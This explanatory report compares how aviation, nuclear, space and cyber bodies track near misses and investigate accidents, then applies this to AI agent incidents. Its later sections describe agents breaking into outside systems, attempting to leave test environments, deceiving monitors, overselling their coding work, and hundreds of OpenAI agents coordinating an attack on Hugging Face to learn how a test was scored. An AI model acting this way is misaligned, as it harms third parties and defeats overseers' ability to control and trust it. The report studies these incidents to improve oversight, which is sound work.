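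A committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reached a similar conclusion in a review for Congress on November 18, 2026. According to UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026), the committee found that the FAA and the Army had not done enough to identify and address recurring collision risks before the accident, and that some of the weaknesses persist. One of its 25 recommendations was to spread flights more evenly through each hour. It also advised Congress to require a public assessment of the airport's safety and capacity before allowing more flights. After the collision, the FAA had cut the limit on arrivals from 36 an hour to 26, then raised it to 30 in January 2026, citing a safety assessment and more staff in the control tower.

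### Why a near miss feels like a success

Experiments help explain why thousands of safe outcomes can reassure people even when they should worry. In one of Dillon and Tinsley's 2008 studies, students, NASA employees and space contractors judged a fictional manager who had skipped safety checks on an unmanned spacecraft. Some participants read that the mission went well, some that a flaw appeared but lucky conditions saved the mission, and some that the same flaw destroyed it. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions. Participants rated him about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much lower after the failure.

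In another study, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive through bad weather that might wreck it. Those who knew that rovers had come through similar weather unharmed were more willing to drive, even though everyone received the same odds of damage. Knowing about the near misses made those odds feel less dangerous.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin's 2012 experiments used scenarios about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water oil drilling. When the details made an earlier event look like a disaster that almost happened, participants became more likely to take precautions. Participants in such studies have no schedule to meet and no colleagues to contradict, so the experiments can't show how large the effect would be in a control tower. But they suggest that an organization should record both how a near miss ended and how it could have ended.

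A precursor score estimates how likely a near miss was to become an accident. A score of 25 in a million lets readers see a pump failure as part of an accident, rather than as a success because the pump was repaired and nobody was hurt. The 15,214 encounters near Washington had no such score.

### A model, an owner and a trigger

To estimate the risk of a collision, the FAA would have needed a model of how a close encounter becomes one. If each of the 85 closest encounters had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a collision, the airport could expect one about every 38 years. If the chance was 1 in 100, it could expect one about every four years, which would justify closing the route at once. The count of encounters is the same in both cases. Without a model, a database of aircraft or AI incidents mainly shows how often people recorded something.

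Someone must also be responsible for the results. At the NRC, one office produces the scores every year and has no plant to keep running. Near Washington, the FAA designed the route and directed the traffic, the Army flew many of the helicopters, and neither did enough about the risk that came from combining the two. Warren Randolph, the NTSB's chief data officer, said in AIN's *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026) that government and industry learned to pool safety data after a series of accidents in the 1990s, once companies had some protection from enforcement. That arrangement encourages people to report, but it doesn't give anyone a duty to close a dangerous route.

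The last requirement is a fixed criterion that triggers action. Suppose the FAA had decided in 2021 to suspend helicopter flights on the route after three encounters of the closest kind in one quarter. Such encounters averaged about 6.5 a quarter, so if they occurred at random and at a steady rate, the rule would have had about a 96 percent chance of suspending flights in the first three months. Such a rule is easy to choose after an accident, and it might close routes at other airports where no collision would ever have happened. But a suspension pending review does little harm compared with a crash, and a route could reopen if the review found it safe.

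The precursor program is weak on this point. A high score is reported to Congress but doesn't shut a plant, and owners receive the finished analysis only for their consideration. The NRC relies on a faster process for immediate decisions. After a transformer failed at the Clinton plant in Illinois in December 2017, staff quickly estimated the chance of core damage at 4 to 9 in a million, and the agency sent a special inspection team. The slower precursor analysis later put the chance at 8 in a million, the NRC reported. People can use a rough estimate within days to decide what to do next, and the refined one is more useful for tracking how risk changes over the years.

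Davis-Besse needed a trigger that did not depend on a probability, because nobody could have calculated the risk from an undiscovered cavity. Workers could, however, see the acid on top of it. A rule that blocked the restart in 2000 until an inspector had examined the bare metal would probably have exposed the leak two years earlier, provided that the plant's managers could not waive it.

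## Tracking the severity of AI incidents over time

AI developers have no equivalent of the nuclear precursor program. The closest is METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public catalogue of cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR grades each case by severity.

METR published its first 44 cases in May 2026 and adds others as it finds them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* still gave the total as 44 about a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. METR's grading method is more useful than its total, which can't show how often incidents happen because it depends on what METR has found and had time to grade.

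### METR's two scales

METR scores each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions). Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from agents that stay within the bounds of their task, through those that subvert routine security or monitoring, to those that resist an active investigation or shutdown. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, then places each incident within its tier. It rates overreach by how hard a person would find it to do the same thing, and deception by how hard the deception would be to discover reliably.

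These tiers offer some protection against threshold drift, because the hundredth agent to interfere with a monitor belongs in the same tier as the first. But their boundaries could shift as oversight improves. If routine monitoring in 2028 catches what would have taken a special investigation in 2026, a grader who applies 2028 standards will put the same act in a lower tier. METR could prevent this by defining "routine" as the monitoring in standard use on a fixed date.

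Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. METR also marks the incidents that came closest to what an agent would need to start running outside its developer's control. These markings make the catalogue resemble a record of precursors, although it does not assign probabilities.

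METR took 18 cases from its own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. It had found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and it chose the 18 because they were interesting. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. That imbalance may reflect how much detail each company published more than how badly its agents behaved, and a company could look better in such a catalogue by publishing less. METR warns that many public accounts contain too little information to grade well. It also cannot rule out that companies missed or did not disclose much more severe incidents.

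Claude Opus 4.7 was probably grading some of its own behavior, since seven of the public cases came from its system card. An agent's reasoning can also mislead an AI grader. In Anthropic's test of one of its AI monitors on a serious incident, the monitor flagged about 1 percent of the agent's actions when it could read the agent's written reasoning, which described the surroundings as simulated, and about 50 percent when it could not. The same grader can therefore give different grades depending on the evidence it sees.

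### How counts mislead

The following figures are invented. They describe a company whose agents become much more widely used from one year to the next.

| | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times as many |
| Incidents | 100 | 400 | 4 times as many |
| Severe incidents | 1 | 20 | 20 times as many |
| Incidents per million runs | 100 | 40 | Down 60% |
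| Severe incidents per million runs | 1 | 2 | Doubled |

The company could truthfully announce that its agents misbehave 60 percent less often even though, as a critic could point out, severe incidents have risen twentyfold. People outside the company have the most reason to care about the number of severe incidents, since each one could cause serious harm. Engineers who want to know whether a new agent is safer need the rate of severe incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found a similar pattern in its agents' unauthorized communication.

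The doubling of the severe rate could be due to chance. If the true rate had been two per million in both years, there would still have been about a 41 percent chance of seeing at most one severe incident in year one. A change of grader could also hide a real increase. If a more lenient grader had moved half of the 20 severe incidents to a lower tier, the severe rate would have appeared to stay at one per million.

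### Public incident databases

To show whether AI incidents are getting worse, a record needs a fixed severity scale, a known denominator such as the number of runs, a grader that doesn't change, and near misses as well as accidents. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone, while the OECD builds its AI Incidents Monitor from news stories. MIT's AI Incident Tracker adds its own labels to the AI Incident Database's records. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) contains 487 records of events involving AI agents. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for AI conversations shared by users that showed scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that users or developers did not intend, or related behavior.

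| Source | Severity scale | Who or what grades | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's catalogue | Four tiers on two scales | METR and an AI model | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Optional labels | Submitters and editors | Yes, if someone reports them |
| OECD monitor | Severity labels | The monitor, from news stories | Yes, if the news covers them |
| MIT tracker | Severity labels | MIT, using existing records | Only those already in the AI Incident Database |
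| Agent Incident Registry | Harm or no harm | One curator, with a second reviewer | Few |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | A 9-point score that decides what counts | Scripts that apply a rubric | Yes, if a user posts about them |

None of these sources records how many times people used AI without an incident. RockCyber, citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. AI may have become more dangerous, people may have used it more, or volunteers may have had more time to report incidents. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that the seven most frequent submitters, counting "Anonymous" as one, accounted for more than 70 percent of the incidents in the database in May 2024. They also found it hard to judge severity from the entries.

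What counts as one incident also varies. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* covers 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents during British government tests. Someone else could have counted ten incidents, one for each run involved, or 19, one for each action.

Trends also depend on whether incidents are dated by when they happened or when they were reported. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers three months of entries by the date the database added them, not the date the events happened. Incidents can come to light months after they happen. According to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on October 9 that one of its models had sent a false tip about a homicide to a Philadelphia police website on July 18. On September 28, the research lab Transluce reported apparent attempts by agents to hack a Canadian government site in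 May and June. A chart by date of disclosure would show an autumn surge made up partly of spring and summer events.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) explain in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the OECD separates incidents, which lead to harm, from hazards, which plausibly could. Its monitor therefore includes near misses in principle. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that news coverage favors events that are novel, emotive or measurably harmful. The threshold for entering a news-based record can therefore also drift. The tenth incident of a kind is less newsworthy than the first, so the count could fall merely because journalists had grown used to such events.

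The Agent Incident Registry has a similar gap. Of its 92 safety failures, cases in which something went wrong without an attacker, 87 caused real harm. In other industries, near misses far outnumber accidents, so the registry has probably missed most near misses. Kumar and colleagues say their data cannot be used to estimate failure rates. In their main group of 336 records, 24 percent involved harm, but that share rises to 40 percent without the ten websites that supplied the most records.

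Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 698 incidents in more than 183,000 posts from October 2025 to March 2026. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. Greater public interest therefore probably explains only part of the increase. But posts about scheming are a poor measure of how often people used agents, which may also have grown quickly.

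The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has continued to count incidents through its Loss of Control Observatory. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reported more than 300 incidents in July, almost twice the number in June. The share with more serious consequences also rose, according to *Число сообщений о «взбесившихся ИИ-агентах» почти удвоилось за месяц* (2026). Publicity about the Hugging Face attack may explain some of July's increase, since it could have made users more likely to notice and report odd behavior. Habituation would reduce reporting, because users who expect agents to ignore instructions have little reason to post about it.

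### Two reviews with a known number of runs

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic stopped all its tests of hacking skill and began searching the records of past tests. By the next day, staff had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of outside organizations. The instructions for the tests stated that the models had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. Anthropic notified the organizations on July 27, and the two it reached had not noticed anything.

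Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported six affected runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. In August, while gathering records for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other cases as severe.

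Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, almost 3,000 times rarer than the July figure. The rate fell because Anthropic had added a huge number of transcripts, many from work unrelated to hacking, not because the models had become safer. To estimate the danger of this particular error, Anthropic would need to know how many hacking tests had an open internet connection, which neither total shows.

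Anthropic also changed its view of how serious the incidents were. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In September, after experiments on the transcripts, it concluded that the models had been reckless and reasoned in a biased way, and that the incidents were worse than the behavior in its earlier system cards. The second judgment rests on much better evidence, but a long-run record should keep both, with their dates. Otherwise a later reader could attribute the harsher judgment to a change in the models rather than to a deeper investigation.

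The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reviewed a much smaller set of 122 runs of one hacking challenge, across seven models. On July 28, a security alert led staff to an agent trying to insert malicious code into a public software project, and they stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in ten of the runs. AISI found no resulting harm.

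Those runs made up 9 of the 43 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (21 percent) and 1 of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3 percent). If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in that direction less than 2 percent of the time. They were not independent, however, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The ten runs are therefore weaker evidence about the models than ten separate incidents would be.

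AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible within its intended scope. AISI's overall figure of 8 percent therefore can't be compared with Anthropic's one in 23,500. AISI acknowledges that it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. A record of how successive models behaved in the same challenge might have prompted it to reconsider sooner.

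Even rates from ordinary use may not be comparable. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling, in which an agent makes its work look more successful than it was, in 1.8 percent of the coding sessions it examined. But each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions, so the figures cannot show which model was more honest.

### Comparing models through system cards

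System cards could provide a better series because developers publish them for their major models, though the tests in them change. Anthropic began its hacking tests in February 2025 with 40 challenges, and by the time of Mythos 5 it was also reporting newer tests of whether a model can find unknown flaws. Developers often have good reason to replace a test, but a new test has no earlier scores for comparison.

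Anthropic uses the term "biased reasoning" for a model's habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies its actions. Earlier system cards described instances of it. Claude Fable 5, for example, rationalized price-fixing in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical. But Anthropic had not closely tracked the behavior or measured it across training runs before investigating the summer's incidents, so readers of the cards could not have seen a trend.

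Anthropic then wrote 12 test scenarios and ran each one five times on models going back to the Claude 4 series. An AI grader scored the results from 1 to 10, with 10 being the worst. Anthropic also ran two other new tests on several generations of models. One was a simulated hacking exercise with no permitted solution, and the other measured whether a model would try to leave its test environment.

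| Model, from older to newer | Biased reasoning, average score | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.5 to 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | About 4 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | About 1.7 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | About 1.6 | 33% | 0% |

The new test was run on older models. One of them, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged about 2.4 for biased reasoning, which was clearly better than Mythos 5. Before Mythos 5's release, Anthropic's existing alignment tests had scored the two models as broadly comparable. The new scores may exaggerate the difference, because Anthropic built the test's scenarios from ones that had drawn biased reasoning out of Mythos 5 and other released models.

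Anthropic emphasizes that its newest models behave better than Mythos 5, and all three tests support that. Whether they behave better than the models before Mythos 5 depends on the test. Mythos 5.1 did far better than Opus 4.7 at staying inside its test environment, but took severely harmful actions more often in the hacking exercise. Anthropic cautions against using these results to rank models precisely, because the results depend on details of the automated tester. A developer that chose which test to report after seeing all the results could show either progress or decline.

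### What to keep fixed

A usable time series would attach a few past incidents to each tier of its severity scale, so that later graders could compare new cases with the same examples. When METR replaces Claude Opus 4.7 as its grader, it could have both the old and new models score all 44 original incidents. If the new model consistently gave lower scores, analysts could adjust for the difference. Regrading requires keeping the original evidence. Ezell and colleagues note that voluntary databases usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning, so nobody can properly regrade their older entries.

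The denominator needs the same care because runs vary in length. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. If a company moved its agents from ten-minute tasks to ten-hour ones, incidents per run could rise sixtyfold without any increase in incidents per hour. Companies should record hours as well as runs, and keep separate totals for agents with and without internet access or safety filters. They should also record both when each incident happened and when they disclosed it, and use the same rule throughout for deciding when several actions count as a single incident.

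Developers could keep a small core of system card tests unchanged for several model generations and run each new test on older models that are still available. They would have to keep some of the core tests private, because models may learn published tests during training. Even private tests become less useful if models learn to recognize when they are being tested, so developers would also need to monitor real use to confirm what falling scores on an old test suggest.

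A fixed scale also can't cover every kind of incident. METR's two scales measure how far an agent went and how much it concealed, but neither directly measures how many agents worked together, which was one of the most striking features of the Hugging Face attack. METR could add a third scale for coordination without changing the first two.

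## Accident boards: the NTSB, the Columbia board and the Cyber Safety Review Board

A severity record can show that anomalies are getting worse, but finding out why is the job of an accident board. The NTSB, which investigated the Washington collision, has done this for American aviation since 1967. The *Columbia* board existed only to investigate the loss of that shuttle. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined major hacking incidents, had little legal protection, and a new administration dismissed its members in January 2025.

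### Independence and control of the evidence

Congress first placed the NTSB inside the Department of Transportation, even though the board often had to investigate the department's own agencies, including the FAA. Congress moved it out in 1974. According to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, lawmakers reasoned that no agency could do this work properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other agency. The president nominates the board's five members for five-year terms, and the Senate must confirm them.

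The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* requires the NTSB to investigate every accident involving a civil aircraft, including collisions with military aircraft. A regulator that has grown used to a danger therefore can't prevent an inquiry by deciding that a crash was too minor. Other federal agencies may take part, but neither they nor the Secretary of Transportation may help decide the cause. The board gives up the lead to the FBI only if the attorney general finds signs of a deliberate crime.

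The board also controls the wreckage. Its staff may enter the site and inspect records, and they alone decide how to test the parts, who tests them and who may watch. Under the U.S. Code, they can demand flight recordings from operators and design data from manufacturers to run their own simulations. A company therefore can't withhold the data and publish only its own interpretation.

### The party system and the courts

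According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, about 400 employees handle some 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* puts the number at about 1,200. The staff need help with either caseload, so the board invites companies and other organizations to join the fact-finding as "parties". The FAA is a party by law. Parties may send only technical experts, not lawyers, and those experts report to the NTSB. The parties check the factual reports for accuracy and may propose their own findings, which the board makes public, but they have no part in the analysis or in writing the final report.

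This arrangement is risky because the engineers who know a part best often work for the company that made it and may have accepted its earlier faults. The board limits their influence by separating facts from judgment, so a manufacturer can correct an error about how a valve works but has no vote on whether the valve caused the crash. This protection is incomplete because the board's analysis still depends on the facts it receives.

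The inquiry ends with a finding of probable cause, the board's judgment of what led to the accident. The finding does not assign blame or liability, and the U.S. Code forbids using any part of the board's report as evidence in a civil suit for damages, though victims can still sue using other evidence. Companies and witnesses therefore have less reason to fight over the report's wording.

The Washington collision shows how a court's inquiry differs from an accident board's. In response to a lawsuit by victims' families, the government said that the helicopter crew and the controllers had contributed to the accident. The Spokesman-Review's *FAA ignored warnings before DCA crash, federal investigators say* reports that the NTSB emphasized that the systems around those people had set them up to fail. A court awarding damages needs to know who was at fault, whereas the board had to find out why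 the FAA had put a helicopter route there and kept it in order to prevent another collision.

The law left some obstacles in place. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that the FAA had denied investigators some reports and that many people had been afraid to talk to them. FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame* quotes her as saying that retaliation occurred even after everyone at a hearing had promised not to retaliate.

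### Recommendations that nobody has to follow

The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. The Secretary of Transportation must answer each recommendation within 90 days and may refuse it, but must give reasons for refusing. The board publishes the recommendation and the reply. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) sets a 30-day deadline for recommendations the board marks as urgent.

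By August 2024, the NTSB had issued more than 15,500 recommendations and closed over 12,700 of them. Recipients had carried out 82 percent of the closed ones, or about two thirds of the total if every open recommendation is counted as not yet carried out. Both figures are high for a body that can only persuade, but neither measures how much safer travel became. The board may favor recommendations it expects recipients to accept, and one rejected recommendation can matter more for safety than many accepted ones.

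*US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'* (Shepardson, 2026) reported in September that the NTSB had rejected the FAA's responses to 11 of 33 recommendations on the Washington collision. The board calls a response unacceptable if the agency disagrees, offers an alternative that would not solve the problem, or takes too long. Some of the 11 may therefore still end in agreement, so they are not directly comparable with the 18 percent of closed recommendations that recipients did not carry out.

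The main dispute concerns ADS-B In, equipment that receives the position signals other aircraft broadcast. In the board's simulations, it would have alerted the airline crew 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter crew 48 seconds before. The FAA has not said whether it will require the equipment. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, said in July that the agency could act on its own but would prefer direction from Congress.

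Congress had not given that direction. The Senate unanimously passed a bill in December 2025, but it fell one vote short in the House under fast-track rules. The House passed a different bill in April by 396 votes to 10. Ryan (2026) reported in *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* that lawmakers left for their August recess without reconciling the two. Meanwhile, the FAA had reviewed helicopter routes in four cities, begun reviews in six more and issued a directive to keep helicopters and airplanes apart.

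Homendy also complained that the FAA had not adopted a simple definition of a close call. The agency still had none a year after the crash. Without a definition, it has no clear basis for setting a fixed criterion for when near misses require action.

### Why outsiders notice drift

The NTSB concluded that controllers at the Washington airport had probably become desensitized to near misses. Its own investigators were better placed to avoid this because they had no earlier decisions of their own to defend. They also read years of records within months, so they could compare the first warning directly with the last, whereas people inside an organization see the same events one at a time. Like any new reviewer, though, investigators keep this advantage only if they can get the original records.

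A board can also uncover warnings that managers rejected. Homendy said that staff throughout the control tower had raised concerns for years and that their superiors had suppressed those concerns. Some of these staff had clearly not grown used to the danger, but they had no way to bypass their managers.

### How foam became a maintenance matter

On January 16, 2003, about 82 seconds after *Columbia*'s launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and struck its left wing. On February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing as the shuttle returned to Earth. The shuttle broke apart, killing all seven crew members.

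NASA appointed the Columbia Accident Investigation Board on the day of the accident, under a plan it had written after *Challenger*. An operator that chooses its own investigators can easily compromise them, and the chairman, retired admiral Harold Gehman, had the board's charter rewritten to make it more independent. The board's 13 members had a staff of more than 120, who examined over 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews. In one test, investigators fired a block of foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 16 inches across. Many people at NASA had doubted that foam could do such damage.

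The shuttle's specifications did not allow the tank to shed dangerous debris. But debris damaged *Columbia* on the program's first flight, in 1981, and NASA had to replace more than 300 heat-resistant tiles. The board later found that foam had come off on more than 80 percent of the 79 flights with usable photographs. Each time, the shuttle landed safely and workers repaired the tiles. NASA came to see foam strikes as a maintenance problem that could delay the next launch but would not endanger the crew.

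The foam that struck *Columbia* came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam over one of the fittings that joined the tank to the shuttle. The board counted seven losses from this ramp in the 72 flights with photographs of it, or about one in ten. If the losses were scattered at random, a reviewer who checked only the previous five flights would have found none about 60 percent of the time. NASA noticed two of the seven only after the board had it re-examine old photographs.

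In October 2002, two flights before *Columbia*'s last, foam from the same ramp hit one of the boosters. Managers had classed the earlier losses of ramp foam they knew about as in-flight anomalies, a category that required a formal resolution. This time they only assigned a study, not due until two more shuttles had flown. This was threshold drift, because they had put the same kind of event in a less serious category without new evidence that it was safe.

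### The echo of *Challenger*

The Columbia board devoted a chapter of its report to comparing the two disasters.

| | *Challenger*, 1986 | *Columbia*, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Original requirement | Hot gas must not reach the O-rings | The tank must not shed dangerous debris |
| First damage | Second flight, 1981 | First flight, 1981 |
| How NASA came to see the damage | Erosion within an acceptable limit | A repair job between flights |
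| Last warning | Engineers objected the night before launch | Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit |
| What managers expected from the engineers | Proof that the launch was unsafe | Proof that the pictures were necessary |

The astronaut Sally Ride, who served on both inquiries, said she heard an echo of *Challenger* in the evidence. The board concluded that NASA had never fixed the organizational causes of the first disaster. For example, its programs still funded the safety staff who were supposed to check them. NASA had followed the Rogers Commission's technical advice much more fully, and the redesigned booster joint never caused another accident. Unlike a joint, which can be inspected before every flight, a safety office can gradually lose its independence without anyone noticing.

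The Columbia board therefore gave NASA's culture as much weight as the foam in explaining the accident. It recommended an independent technical authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule, and cited the Navy's submarine safety program as a model. Only this authority could grant waivers from technical requirements, and it would decide what counted as an anomaly. Under this plan, a project manager could not waive a launch constraint himself, as Mulloy had done with the O-rings.

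The board also found about 3,200 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA had left more than a third of them unreviewed for ten years. This supports the board's criticism, but the investigators knew that the foam had been fatal, while managers had faced thousands of accepted risks without knowing which one would cause the next accident. The board's account is therefore very good evidence that NASA's threshold had moved, but weaker evidence that a careful manager would have picked out the foam in advance.

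### A cyber board without legal powers

The Cyber Safety Review Board was modeled on the NTSB, as Rosenzweig (2026) notes in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, but had few of its powers. President Joe Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and its first members took their seats in February 2022. It could not issue subpoenas and relied on voluntary cooperation, according to Hanson (2026) in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*. It also could not choose its own cases. The president, the Secretary of Homeland Security or the head of CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, had to assign them.

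The Cyber Safety Review Board drew its members from government and industry. Including industry made sense because much of the expertise in computer security is in private companies, but those companies may compete with the one under review or do business with it. The NTSB lets companies help establish the facts but bars them from deciding the cause, whereas the cyber board's industry members helped reach its conclusions. Representative Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, complained in 2025 that the board had no mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest.

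The board nevertheless published a severe report on Microsoft in April 2024. The year before, hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft key to forge login credentials and read the email of senior American officials. The board blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors by Microsoft and called the company's security culture inadequate. Microsoft had not detected the loss of the key, and it learned of the intrusion from a customer, the State Department.

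The Cyber Safety Review Board also got Microsoft to correct the public record. In September 2023, Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers probably obtained the key. It told the board in November that this explanation was inaccurate, but did not correct it publicly until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. Without an outside inquiry, customers might have gone on believing that Microsoft had found the cause. The board did not need a subpoena because Microsoft cooperated, but it would have had little recourse against a company that refused.

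On January 20, 2025, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, Benjamine Huffman, removed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. His memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a campaign in which hackers linked to China had broken into American telecommunications networks. It never published its findings. A memo was enough to stop the work because the board existed only by executive order, whereas abolishing the NTSB would take an act of Congress.

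In May 2025, four Democratic senators asked the Department of Homeland Security to restore the Cyber Safety Review Board (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025). As of late November 2026, the board still had no members and nothing had replaced it. Bills to create a successor, including one described in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026), will lapse if Congress does not pass them by January 3, 2027.

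That November, Microsoft's email service, the FAA's network, JPMorgan Chase's systems and the National Security Agency's classified network all had failures within six days. Hanson reports that no federal agency has published an account examining them together, and that the affected organizations have largely investigated themselves. The old board might not have reviewed these failures, since all three of its completed reviews concerned a security flaw or hackers rather than an accidental outage.

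### What boards can and cannot prevent

An accident board usually begins work after the harm. It can give advice before its final report, as the NTSB did with its early recommendation on the Washington helicopter route, but by then 67 people had died, even though near-miss data had shown the danger for years. Boards are therefore a poor substitute for a criterion that triggers action after near misses, particularly where the first accident could be very large.

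Accident boards also depend on somebody noticing the accident. An airliner crash is hard to hide, and the NTSB sets rules on which accidents people must report. A stolen key or a misbehaving AI agent may leave no visible damage, and the company responsible may be the only one that knows. Giving a board automatic jurisdiction over such events would accomplish little unless companies had to report them.

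Agencies can also ignore the board's recommendations. Homendy said the board had recommended ADS-B-type equipment "over and over and over again" after earlier midair collisions. Officials who receive the same advice for decades can get used to the advice as well. The duty to reply offers some protection, because an agency that rejects a recommendation must give written reasons that later investigators can check.

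The evidence that boards reduce accidents is mostly historical and fairly weak. The Washington collision was the deadliest American air disaster since 2001, which suggests a long period of improvement under the NTSB. But aircraft, navigation and pilot training also improved over those decades, and airlines began pooling their safety data. Most countries with large airline industries have an accident board, so researchers have few similar countries without one to compare them with. The case for boards rests more on individual investigations that found a cause the operator had missed or misjudged.

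The shuttle flew 22 more times after *Columbia* without losing a crew, but that doesn't settle the matter either. Even if the risk had stayed at its earlier level of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights would have been about two in three. There is better evidence that NASA's alarm threshold changed. On the first flight after the disaster, in July 2005, a large piece of foam broke off the tank again but missed the shuttle. NASA did not launch another shuttle for almost a year, whereas in 2002 managers had responded to a foam strike by assigning a study and continuing to fly.

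## Outside investigations of AI incidents in 2026

No accident board had authority over OpenAI when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, but Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who wrote that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under human control, conducted the main outside inquiry.

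### The terms of the inquiry at OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported both their findings and the terms of their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They agreed on those terms with OpenAI on July 29 and planned to spend two days on its premises. After they questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data and pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. They took no payment, but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis.

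OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the main model in the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated and made unavailable to its own researchers as well.

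At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection method can miss agents that took part without leaving those signs. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators thought this greatly improved their report. OpenAI was willing to help, but it was free to stop after the first visit.

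Each of the three investigators would have had to read about 72 transcripts a day for six days, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack. The investigators warn that these agents had much worse judgment than human researchers and that the agents' work was hard to check. In one case, an AI analyst described an agent's malicious and deceptive act so mildly that the account was misleading, and an AI reviewer then suggested that the analyst might have overstated the concern. The investigators had no specific evidence that either had played down the deception intentionally. Still, an AI reviewer that rates misconduct too leniently can cause the investigation itself to underreact to it.

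### What the investigators learned

Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had first reported that its agents broke in to steal solutions to their test. But Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. An unintentional flaw in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible to solve in the intended way.

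Protecting the answers better would not have removed the agents' main motive, but checking the test for impossible tasks might have weakened it. The agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognized it was outside their assignment, so clearer instructions alone would probably not have stopped them.

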